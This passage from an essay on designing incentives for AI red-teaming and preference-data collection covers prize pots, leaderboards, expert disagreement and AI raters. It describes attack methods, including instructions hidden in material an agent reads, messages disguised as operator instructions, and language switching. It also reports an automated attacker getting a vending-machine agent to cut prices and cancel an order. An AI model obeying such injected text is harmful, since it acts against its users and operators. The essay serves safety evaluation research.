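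The experiment also can't show whether points make people more accurate or just more conventional. The standard was an average of five workers' ratings, so someone who guessed what others would say would also have scored well. The main analysis left out five sentence pairs on which the most common rating differed from the standard, although Huang and Fu report similar results with all 20 pairs.

Workers did about equally well whether the earlier ratings used to score them were good or bad, which is encouraging for organisers who have no known answers. Huang and Fu concluded that people took more care simply because they knew someone would evaluate their work. Over 20 questions, players have little time to learn that the scores are unreliable, but regular players would have longer.

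Red-teamers often start without any points to earn. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who attacked language models in the weeks after ChatGPT's release. Most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun, and typically spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. One described getting "trapped for an hour or two" by a question about what a model would do. Several worried about the harm models might cause and wanted to show that the models' safeguards were weak. Others hoped for attention online or a job. Professional red-teamers may have less choice of subject. Some of those Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed took up the work because of legal requirements or their employer's priorities.

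The outputs hobbyists enjoy finding are not always the ones a developer most needs to know about. Inie and colleagues' interviewees set themselves challenges such as getting a model to explain how to raise the dead. One interviewee reached about 100,000 people with a post in which ChatGPT rewrote a rap song in the style of Chaucer, which is not a safety failure.

Paying players lets an organiser direct this effort, but it may weaken the motives they already have. *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1973 experiment with preschool children who liked to draw. Children who had been promised a reward later drew less in their free time than children who had received no reward or an unexpected one, and the drawings they made for the reward were rated slightly worse. Santy and colleagues recommend recognising contributors afterwards instead of promising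 payment. Preschool drawing is very different from checking an AI's calculation, though, and in the marble experiment described earlier, people who could earn money for accuracy did more unpaid extra work than people on a flat fee.

Fun has not kept many data games going. Santy and colleagues know of no game that has supplied machine learning with data over a long period. The lasting examples they give, such as the protein-folding game Foldit and the astronomy projects on Zooniverse, come from other fields, and their players can see that they are helping science.

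Visitors to a voting platform want an answer to their question. Santy and colleagues describe other products that gather data while serving their users, such as robot vacuum cleaners that map a home as they clean it. Preference data benefits from this arrangement because people ask about things they care about. But an Arena visitor has the answers before she votes. Voting reveals the models' names, which rewards her whether or not she voted carefully. If the answer on the left solves her problem, she may never read the one on the right. That could help to explain why Arena found that people whose ordinary chats it had turned into comparisons tended to favour the answer on the left.

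### Easy targets and prize pots

If every success earns the same reward, players do best by attacking whatever breaks most easily. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that in the 2025 Gray Swan challenge, attacks hidden in material the agent processed had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. A player who wanted as many successes as possible would have chosen hidden attacks wherever the rules allowed them, even if a developer was more worried about direct ones.

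Organisers can offer more points for harder targets, but they have to guess the difficulty in advance. A public contest at the hacking convention DEF CON in 2023 used a game board with set point values. Michigan Public (2023) reported that one challenge, getting a model to make false claims about a historical political figure or event, was worth 20 points. Players could choose their challenges, according to CyberScoop. If a 20-point challenge takes five minutes and a 50-point challenge takes 25, players earn 240 points an hour from the easy one and 120 from the hard one, so 50 points is still too few for the hard one.

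Some hacking contests use dynamic scoring, in which a challenge is worth more points the fewer teams have solved it, as Hacking-Lab's *Flag Scoring System* describes. This corrects a bad initial guess about difficulty, but a challenge may also have few solvers because few teams found it interesting.

OpenAI used a prize pot to similar effect. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) hired 127 people to attack three systems: GPT-5-Mini, a version trained to resist such attacks, and that version with a second model checking its replies. Each person received ten assignments, each pairing one system with one type of task, such as making the model reveal a secret number. Each pairing had its own pot, and OpenAI added $30 to it for every person assigned, on top of their normal pay. Everyone who succeeded shared the pot, which usually held $510 because 17 people were assigned.

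The table combines the published success rates with an estimate of what the pot would pay. The estimate assumes that all 17 people have the same independent chance of success, and that nobody collects the pot if all of them fail.

| System | Assignments that succeeded | Average attempts | Estimated bounty for a person who succeeds | Estimated average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36% | 33 | $83 | $30 |
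| Trained version | 12% | 52 | $225 | $26 |
| Trained version with checker | 7% | 43 | $302 | $21 |

If OpenAI had paid a flat $83 for each success, the average would have been $30 on the weakest system and about $10 and $6 on the other two. The pot makes hard targets almost as attractive as easy ones, and nobody has to estimate their difficulty beforehand.

People made more attempts on the two stronger systems, but this is only weak evidence that the pot motivated them, because anyone who stops after succeeding will need more attempts on a harder target whatever the pay. The number of attempts fell when OpenAI added the checker, so some people may have given up despite the larger bounty. Without a comparison group on flat pay, the pot's effect remains uncertain.

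### Speed bonuses

A bonus for speed gives players a reason to start with a method they already know. In the 2025 challenge, one of the most common methods was to disguise a message as new instructions from the system's operator. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that variants of this method broke every model and achieved every forbidden behaviour. A player racing against others would sensibly try it before developing a new one.

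Players also build up a stock of attacks during a contest. OpenAI's o3 model joined the 2025 challenge late, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated the measured success rate of attacks on it. Players could use methods that had already worked on other models, so comparing o3 with models they had attacked as beginners would be unfair.

The challenge also gave prizes for the first break of a target and for the total number of breaks, each with its own leaderboard. A first-break prize sends players to targets that nobody has broken, but it still favours the fastest players. Because the organisers used all these prizes together, the results can't show how each one affected players' choices.

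### Ratings and held-back finds

A leaderboard can rank players by skill instead of by their number of successes. LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* describes a platform whose first game is Bad Words, in which players try to make a model say a particular rude word. The platform treats each round as a match between the player and a model and prompt together. It adds the model's rating to the prompt's and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate the player's chance of winning.

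Suppose a player is rated 2 and the model and prompt are each rated 0.5, which gives her a 73% chance of winning. After the round, the platform adjusts the ratings in proportion to how surprising the result was. Her rating rises by 0.27 of a fixed step if she wins and falls by 0.73 of a step if she loses. Against a target she beats 95% of the time, she would gain 0.05 of a step for a win and lose 0.95 for a defeat.

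A player's average gain is zero if the ratings are accurate, so she can't climb the leaderboard by beating easy targets. Separate ratings for models and prompts also help show whether she won because the model was weak or because the word was easy to obtain.

This system has its own drawbacks. A player whose rating is too high after a lucky run should expect it to fall if she keeps playing, so she can protect her rank by stopping. The rating also doesn't favour new methods, because a player can keep a high rating by repeating a trick that still works. LMSYS presents the platform mainly as a way to have fun and practise. It doesn't consider an easily persuaded model to be worse, since some users may want a model that does what they ask.

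Leaderboards may also encourage players to hold back their best attacks. Suppose an attack would win a $500 first-break prize today, and there is a 20% chance that someone else will claim the prize within a week. Waiting a week costs the player $100 on average. Keeping the attack secret could be worth more than $100 if new targets are due next week and submitting it now would let rivals copy it or developers fix the flaw. Contests that return every few months give players more reason to hold attacks back.

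Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often players do this. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed shared their attacks freely and took care to credit others, but the researchers had looked for people who posted their attacks online, so they were unlikely to meet anyone who kept attacks secret.

OpenAI designed its prize pot to discourage players from sharing attacks. The only player to break a system earns the whole $510, but if she tells one colleague how, her share falls to $255. Guo and colleagues wanted to measure what individuals could do alone, and copied attacks would have made players look more skilled than they were. The pot gives players no reason to hide an attack from the organiser, who has to see it before paying. But it also stops players from improving each other's ideas, which is how some of the strongest attacks in Tensor Trust were developed.

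### Paying for a broader flaw

The 2024 DEF CON contest shows how a scoring rule can change what players look for. Participants attacked OLMo, an open language model, and tried to show that it behaved worse than stated in its model card, a document describing its abilities and limits. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, players had to prove that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs, so a single bad reply was not enough.

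Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, won the grand prize for the best single submission and described how in an article for the centre. He began with an ordinary attack, which got dangerous information out of the model by switching between languages. It earned a bounty after he followed the judges' advice and added some statistics. On the second day, the organisers announced a higher tier for substantial flaws, which required hundreds of samples. After talking to one of the organisers, he stopped looking for single bad replies and looked for what was missing from the model card.

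He found that the model would give legal advice and summarise laws that did not exist. He submitted eight prompts that reliably produced such summaries. A judge replied that the report was close to earning a higher bounty but needed 20 different prompts. He wrote 12 more, citing "such motivation (both monetary and interpersonal)". The organisers later added a warning about professional advice to the model card.

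The threshold rewarded him for showing that the problem was general, which paying for each success would not have done. It could also have produced padding, since most of his additional prompts asked the same kind of question about another invented document. The repetition was useful here because it showed that the failure didn't depend on one made-up law. He was also a winner with access to helpful organisers and judges, and players who found the new tier confusing and gave up might describe it differently.

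The organisers also began to require submissions in English, because the judges had trouble grading Japanese and Korean. Unfortunately, this ruled out the kind of failure he had found first. *A Gamified Evaluation and Recruitment Platform for Low Resource Language Machine Translation* (2025) suggests the opposite incentive, giving people who evaluate translations more valuable badges for languages that have few evaluators. The proposal has not been tested on players.

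*Crowd-SFT* (Sotiropoulos, Valapu and colleagues, 2025) proposes rewarding people for the effect of their data instead of its volume. Each group of users trains its own copy of a model. The copy that comes closest to an expert's target becomes the starting point for the next round, and all users receive points according to their group's rank. In simulations with film preferences, users' points corresponded closely to a standard estimate of each user's contribution.

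The simulated users did not change their behaviour to earn more points, so the result is little evidence of how people would respond. The method also needs a target, and if that target is one expert's taste, users with different tastes earn fewer points even if they are honest, much as players with minority views did in the agreement games.

### Whether fun distorts preferences

Huang and Fu's game improved ratings on a task with an accepted standard. It is harder to say whether a game changes what people prefer, and no experiment seems to have compared how the same people choose between AI answers inside and outside a game.

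People who play for amusement are likely to ask different questions from people who need practical help. They may ask more often for jokes, riddles and arguments and less often for help with a tax form, so a reward model trained on their votes would learn less about tax forms. They may also choose the livelier of two answers even when the duller one is more useful. The organiser could correct the mix of questions by giving some of them more weight, but couldn't correct a change in how players judge answers without knowing how large it was.

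Santy and colleagues also point out that people differ in what they find rewarding, so a game may attract some groups and put off others. Inie and colleagues interviewed mostly men. They approached twelve practitioners who were not men, but only four agreed to an interview.

Playing the attacker may also affect how serious a failure seems. Inie and colleagues remark that someone who has goaded a model for twenty turns to get a toxic reply will probably not be very shocked by it. An ordinary user who received the same reply without warning might be shocked. Attackers asked to rate the harm they have found could therefore rate it too low, or too high if more serious failures earn more points.

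An organiser could test for such effects by randomly assigning people to judge the same pairs of answers either in a game or on a plain form. If 60% of the game group and 50% of the form group preferred the funnier answer, with 1,000 people in each group, a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. Differences in the questions or between the people would also be unlikely to explain it, because both groups saw the same pairs and were assigned at random.

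### Distress and unpaid work

Turning harmful material into a game can hurt the people who play. Attackers usually know what they are looking for, which gives them some protection, but one of Inie and colleagues' interviewees was testing a counselling model with everyday problems when it told him to kill himself. Reviewers are more exposed than attackers in one respect, because they see what many players have produced and didn't choose any of it. There is little direct evidence on how often either group suffers lasting distress.

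Players who can choose their challenges, as they could at DEF CON in 2023, can avoid subjects that upset them. Organisers can also replace the harmful goal with a harmless one. In Tensor Trust, players try to make the model say "access granted", and OpenAI's red-teamers tried to extract secret numbers or banned words. A program can check whether a player has reached such a goal, so no reviewer has to read anything disturbing.

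Harmless goals can still produce useful safety training. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on tasks with such goals, using attacks written by another model. When they gave it a written safety policy after training, its rate of unsafe behaviour was 0.7%, compared with 6.6% before the training. They had not trained it on the harmful requests used in that test. Harmless goals can't fully replace harmful ones, though, because a game about secret numbers can't reveal which dangerous subjects a model knows too much about. Inie and colleagues also wonder whether a contest with one fixed target phrase changes people's strategies.

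Even players who enjoy themselves may be doing work that a company would otherwise have to pay for. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* whether the public is being protected or is "a resource being used". They note that public events let people test systems that companies have already built, but give them no say in what gets built. They also think participants benefit by learning how these systems fail.

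Prize money can amount to low pay even when it looks generous. If each of the 1.8 million attempts in the 2025 challenge took one minute, the players worked for 30,000 hours and earned an average of $5.73 an hour. Anthropic's red-teamers on Upwork received $20 an hour. Since prizes depend on results, many players probably earned nothing. OpenAI avoids leaving people unpaid by combining normal pay with a shared bounty, but this means it also pays people who find nothing.

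Unfair treatment can also damage the data. Santy and colleagues describe how users of the programming site Stack Overflow altered or deleted their own posts because they objected to others profiting from them. Arena's voters get free access to models in return for their votes, but no share of the revenue from its evaluation service. Santy and colleagues suggest giving contributors a stake in the value of their data, but admit that it is hard to work out what one person's data is worth.

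### Releasing working attacks

A successful contest gives its organiser a collection of working attacks. Publishing them lets other researchers check the verdicts and build defences, but it also lets anyone else use the attacks. Inie and colleagues' interviewees mostly favoured openness, and one wanted the public to see that developers did not have their models under control. Only one interviewee mentioned a complaint, which came from someone who thought publicising attacks encouraged more of them.

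LMSYS planned to publish the data from its game after a short delay, so that developers could respond first. This carries little risk when the attacks only produce rude words, but a delay gives less protection against attacks that work on many models. In the 2025 Gray Swan challenge, attacks that beat the more resistant models also tended to work on weaker ones. If the developer of a strong model fixes a flaw within a month and the attack is then published, users of weaker models may still be at risk.

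The organisers of the 2025 challenge kept their test set on a private leaderboard, partly to prevent misuse and partly to stop developers from training their models to pass the test. They publicly described the main methods but printed a widely effective attack only in shortened form. Outsiders can learn what kinds of attack to expect, but they have to trust the organisers that the attacks in the test set really succeeded.

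## Which tasks ordinary players can do, and which need experts or machines

Checking whether an attack succeeded can take knowledge that most players don't have. The ESP Game avoided this problem because almost anyone could say what a picture showed. It also needed human players, because the computers of 2003 could not do this. Much safety data, by contrast, requires judgements that are too hard for ordinary players or that AI models can now make.

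### What a player has to know

| Judgement | What it takes | Who can usually make it |
|---|---|---|
| Is this reply an insult? | The language and local usage | Most players from the community concerned |
| Is this date or figure right? | A reliable source and a few minutes | Patient players |
| Is this good advice for someone in crisis? | Clinical experience and a view of what an AI should do | Specialists, who may disagree |
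| Would this answer help someone make a weapon or break into a network? | Detailed knowledge of the field | Specialists |
| Did this agent break a rule during a long task? | The rules, the software and time to read the record | Trained players, if the questions are narrow |

Checking a date takes more patience than expertise. The Berkeley students who compared answers for Arena looked facts up, but a speed bonus would discourage game players from doing the same.

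Looking things up helps less with dangerous subjects. A player might confirm every sentence of an answer about a virus and still not know whether it would help anyone cause harm, because that depends on which steps are difficult in practice. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used automated detectors to judge an AI attacker's results on unfamiliar goals, although the researchers would have preferred human judges. The paper notes that telling whether such violations are harmful takes specialised expertise.

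Long records of an agent's actions are tedious to read, but people can agree when judging them. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), two people compared pairs of records using written criteria for each kind of task, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.71 to 0.86. However, AI judges had already removed the pairs on which their own verdicts were inconsistent, and those were probably the hardest.

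### Three psychiatrists with three standards

Hiring experts doesn't guarantee agreement. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis and eating disorders, and collected 360 replies from four AI models. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with the scoring guide and discussing their differences. Each then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

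The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies. By a common convention, a value below 0.40 is poor. The table shows four of the eight factors, including the most and least reliable.

| Factor | Reliability of one psychiatrist | Reliability of the average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity about the AI's limits | 0.09 | 0.22 |
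| Severity of potential harm | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 |

The psychiatrists disagreed most about some of the most dangerous cases. Their scores differed from their average by about 0.60 points for replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD.

In interviews, each psychiatrist described a consistent approach. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply might drive them away. C stressed cultural context. For clarity about limits, C gave high marks only to replies that reminded the user that the model was an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, so C scored 332 of the 360 a 2. A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional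 help, and scored every reply 3, 4 or 5.

If an organiser used psychiatrist C's scores on this factor as the correct answers to test items, psychiatrist A would get at least 92% of them wrong, while a player who typed "2" every time without reading would get 92% right. If the organiser instead used the midpoint between A's 4 and C's 2, both psychiatrists would fail.

Hiring more psychiatrists would make the average steadier. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k similar raters has reliability

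kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.087, you would have to average ratings from 32 psychiatrists to reach a reliability of 0.75, the conventional threshold for "excellent". That average would be precise, but it would combine incompatible standards. Paying psychiatrists to agree would also raise the measured reliability, but only by teaching some of them to report a standard they don't hold.

The study used only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so it can't show how common such disagreement is. Each scored every reply only once, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from each psychiatrist's own inconsistency. Differences in scores may also exaggerate the problem for preference data, since a strict rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same reply. But psychiatrists disagree about patients too. Jafari and colleagues cite trials in which clinicians diagnosed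 the same people, and their agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the disorder.

### Experts choosing between research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied how researchers judge which of two AI safety research proposals is better, a question with even less of an accepted standard. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field and had an AI model write 135 proposals. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked each researcher's preferences against those of the other pair, who had discussed the proposal separately.

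Before the discussions, preferences matched 53% of the time, barely above chance. Afterwards, they matched 49% of the time across all 353 preferences, but 68% of the time among the 65 for which the researcher reported strong confidence. Discussion therefore didn't increase agreement between the groups overall, but it seems to have helped researchers recognise which cases they could judge reliably, partly by exposing simple mistakes such as misreading a proposal.

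For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. They estimate that other researchers would match these labels 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time.

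The 77% therefore applies to clear cases from a much larger and more doubtful set. An organiser could use those cases to test players, but someone who passed might do no better than chance on the rest. A commenter on *TASTE* at the forum LessWrong also calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. More time might improve agreement, but it would make each label more expensive.

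Discussion can also lead experts to agree because they conform to the group, which Jafari and colleagues worry will happen if they talk for too long. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with people outside the discussion, which guards against mistaking conformity for accuracy.

### Training and promoting players

Some games teach ordinary players to do specialised work. In Eyewire, which opened in 2012, players trace nerve cells through images of a mouse's retina. Several people trace the same small block independently and earn points for matching the consensus. More experienced players then check the consensus. Foldit begins with practice puzzles that introduce its tools one by one. A program then scores each protein shape by estimating its energy, so new players can tell whether they are improving without a degree in biology.

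Both games can promote people by skill because they have a way to recognise it. A nerve cell has a real path through the tissue, so a player's tracing can be right or wrong, and a Foldit player with a better score has found a better shape by the program's measure. An organiser could promote reviewers of agents' records in a similar way, starting them on short records in which a program has already confirmed what the agent did. For advice to people in crisis, the organiser would first have to choose whose judgement earns promotion, because players who had learned from psychiatrist A would fail psychiatrist C's exam.

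As AI improved, it took over much of the easy work in Eyewire, and most of what remained went to people with training. About 350,000 people had played the original game by March 2025. For its successor, Eyewire II, a more advanced AI traced the cells first, and 111 people corrected its work: 28 scientists, 72 paid, trained specialists, and only 11 volunteers. The early version of Eyewire II was open only to Eyewire players above a certain rank.

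An organiser can give skilled players' votes more weight instead of excluding beginners, as Dawid and Skene's method does. But a player who recognises insults 90% of the time may be guessing about biology, in which case her biology votes should get no weight. The organiser therefore has to estimate each player's skill separately for each subject, which takes more test items.

### Splitting a hard judgement into smaller ones

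Comparing two long answers is difficult partly because the reader has to remember one while reading the other. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, built an interface that makes this easier:

1. A language model splits each answer into short claims, each containing one piece of information.
2. A program estimates how relevant each claim is to the user's question and fades the less relevant ones.
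3. Lines connect similar claims in the two answers, so that the reader can see where they differ.

The original answers stay on the screen, and the reader still chooses between them as a whole.

In an experiment, 160 people each compared five pairs of answers with the DxHF interface and five with an ordinary one. Their choices matched the label in an existing preference dataset 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it. Among people who were not fully certain of their choices, the improvement was 6.4 percentage points. Each comparison took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF.

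The 4.7-point gain may be worth the extra time, because collecting more votes also takes time. If three people used the ordinary interface and made independent errors, their majority would match the label about 67% of the time, roughly the same as one person using DxHF. The two extra votes would probably take longer than the 18 seconds DxHF adds, since the researchers excluded anyone who spent less than ten seconds on a response. This comparison is rough because the experiment used only ten pairs, and people may make the same mistakes on them. The "correct" label was also only an earlier person's preference.

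Shi and colleagues removed questions that required professional knowledge, so their experiment can't show whether splitting lets ordinary players replace experts. They also say the interface doesn't suit judgements of tone or style, which depend on the whole text.

Some factual errors also depend on how the parts fit together. In the earlier example, the model gave an adult dose to someone asking about a child. A player who checked only the dose would find it in a reference book and might accept it. She would catch the error if the organiser asked, "Does this dose suit a patient of this age?" But the organiser has to know to ask that, so splitting the task moves some of the expertise from the player to the person who writes the questions.

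Raters can agree almost perfectly when the questions are precise. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests how AI systems that act in physical settings respond to risks. Two experts scored 400 responses, giving separate yes-or-no verdicts on parts of each response, such as whether it identified the source of danger and whether it chose a suitable next action. Their kappa was at least 0.97 on every part. By contrast, *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.17 between a non-expert and a professional team who labelled research questions in astronomy. The researchers plan to use fewer labels and define them by conditions that people can check.

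These tasks differ in much more than how the organisers divided them, so the contrast doesn't prove that splitting causes agreement. It also can't settle what standard to apply. Any player can report whether a mental-health reply includes a statement that it comes from an AI. But A and C disagreed about whether every reply should include one, and the organiser has to decide that before turning the players' observations into a score.

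### Deciding what specialists should see

Specialists are too expensive to check everything, so an organiser might ask them to review only what ordinary players have flagged. That saves money but misses errors that players don't notice. Suppose 50 of 1,000 chemistry answers contain an error that usually takes a chemist to spot, and players flag ten of those 50 and no others. Chemists who review the flagged answers will confirm all ten errors and may conclude that the players are doing well, although the other 40 errors remain.

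The organiser can discover this by also giving the chemists 100 random answers that nobody flagged. They should find about four errors, which suggests about 40 among all 990. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but it would show that the players are missing most of the errors.

Disagreement can also help with the selection. Jafari and colleagues recommend measuring reliability separately for each factor, asking experts to state their approach before they start, and sending cases they disagree on for closer human review. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends periodic human checks of automated verdicts, especially on cybersecurity, harmful biology and autonomous agents. An ordinary player's approval is also weak evidence on these subjects.

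### Automated attackers

Computers can now do much of the attacking. In late 2024, OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* reported that automated attackers were good at producing many examples but often repeated known strategies or tried new ones that didn't work.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a much stronger attacker. Training rewarded the attacker for causing real failures in a group of other models, and rewarded those models for resisting while still completing their original tasks. As the other models improved, the attacker had to find stronger and more varied attacks. An early version found a new class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1.

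OpenAI recreated a contest in which red-teamers hide attacks in material that AI agents read, and used it to compare GPT-Red with human red-teamers. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios, but its attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for people. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, calling it "very, very good at finding exactly what will work". GPT-Red also attacked a working AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item and cancel another customer's order.

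An organiser who has access to a system like GPT-Red and wants more successful attacks on known goals therefore has little reason to run a contest for ordinary players. Most outside organisers can't use GPT-Red itself, because OpenAI keeps it internal. OpenAI still uses human red-teamers alongside it.

For each of GPT-Red's training scenarios, OpenAI had defined what the attacker could control and what counted as success. People can also report problems that nobody specified in advance. In 2024, for example, red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model could unintentionally imitate the user's voice. An attacker rewarded only for leaking data would not have been rewarded for reporting this.

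A model that resists an automated attacker might still fail against a person who tries a different attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, fails on 0.05% of those typed directly into the chat. This low rate shows only that it has learned to resist GPT-Red.

### AI raters

AI models can also replace many human reviewers when the standard is clear. In *Intent Laundering* (2026), an AI judge agreed with the majority of three experts on whether a response was safe in 90 of 100 cases, while pairs of experts agreed 82% of the time. Matching a majority is easier than matching one other person. If three people agree in pairs 82% of the time on a yes-or-no question, each sides with the majority 91% of the time on average. The AI judge therefore did about as well as a typical expert, although each expert's own vote counted toward the majority.

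AI raters do worse on close comparisons, as *TASTE* and *VA-Judger* (2026) both show. In *VA-Judger*, a project to train a reward model for videos with sound, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on only 60% of 200 pairs of clips that were similar in quality. The researchers therefore had people label all 9,146 of their hard pairs.

An organiser could try to find the hard cases by asking several AI models and sending people the ones the models disagree on. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) tested such a filter on grammar corrections. When three AI judges were unanimous, their choice matched the human consensus 77.4% of the time, compared with 57.9% when they were split. But people also agreed less on the split cases, so human votes there would be noisier too. The sample was small, with 50 unanimous and 50 split pairs, and the percentages exclude pairs without a human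 consensus.

Agreement between AI models is a poor substitute for agreement with people. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), experts and AI models judged the significance of points raised in reviews of scientific papers. On a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance, two experts agreed at 0.44, an AI model and an expert at 0.43 to 0.55, and two AI models at 0.83 to 0.88. One AI model therefore predicted an expert's view about as well as another expert could, but replacing three experts with three AI models would have hidden most of the disagreement. The astronomy study found the same pattern, with a kappa of 0.60 between two leading models from different companies.

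Organisers can combine cheap AI labels with a smaller number of human ones, and *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) develops a way to correct the AI's bias. As a simplified example, suppose an AI prefers the longer answer in 70% of a random sample of pairs, while people prefer it in 55%. If the AI prefers the longer answer in 68% of a much larger set, the organiser can subtract the 15-point difference and estimate that people would prefer it in about 53%. The correction depends on the people who judge the sample voting honestly, so the organiser still needs quality controls, though for far fewer votes.

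### What people still add

People have an authority over their own preferences that no AI rater can have. *VA-Judger* favors human labels partly because the finished reward model should represent human preference. An AI may predict a user's choice very well, but when it predicts A and she prefers B, the prediction is wrong. This is true for experts and ordinary users alike, so a voting platform doesn't need to test visitors' expertise before counting their preferences. It does need to know that the choices are their own, which is why players who secretly copy an AI do so much damage.

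Ordinary players are authorities on their own preferences, but not on facts. A player can say that she found a medical answer reassuring, but her vote is poor evidence that the treatment works. If organisers collect both kinds of judgement with one button, they can't tell which kind a vote represents.

Ordinary people also know about harms that specialists may never have encountered. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note that most red-teaming datasets use English, and that formal tests rarely include harms such as misgendering and coded hate speech. Jafari and colleagues suggest that patients, caregivers and community health workers may judge replies about mental health by different standards from psychiatrists. Including these groups would probably increase disagreement, but it would also show the organiser which standards the psychiatrists had left out.

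Players with this knowledge don't have to be good at attacking models. In Adversarial Nibbler, the picture of a cat's eye mattered because local participants could explain why it might be harmful. A contest could ask players to describe such harms, have an automated attacker search for requests that produce them, and let people from the same community judge the results. The attacker in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* already accepts new goals in plain language. But its developers didn't specifically train or test it to write attacks in languages other than English, so it might miss a failure that appears only when someone writes in Pidgin.
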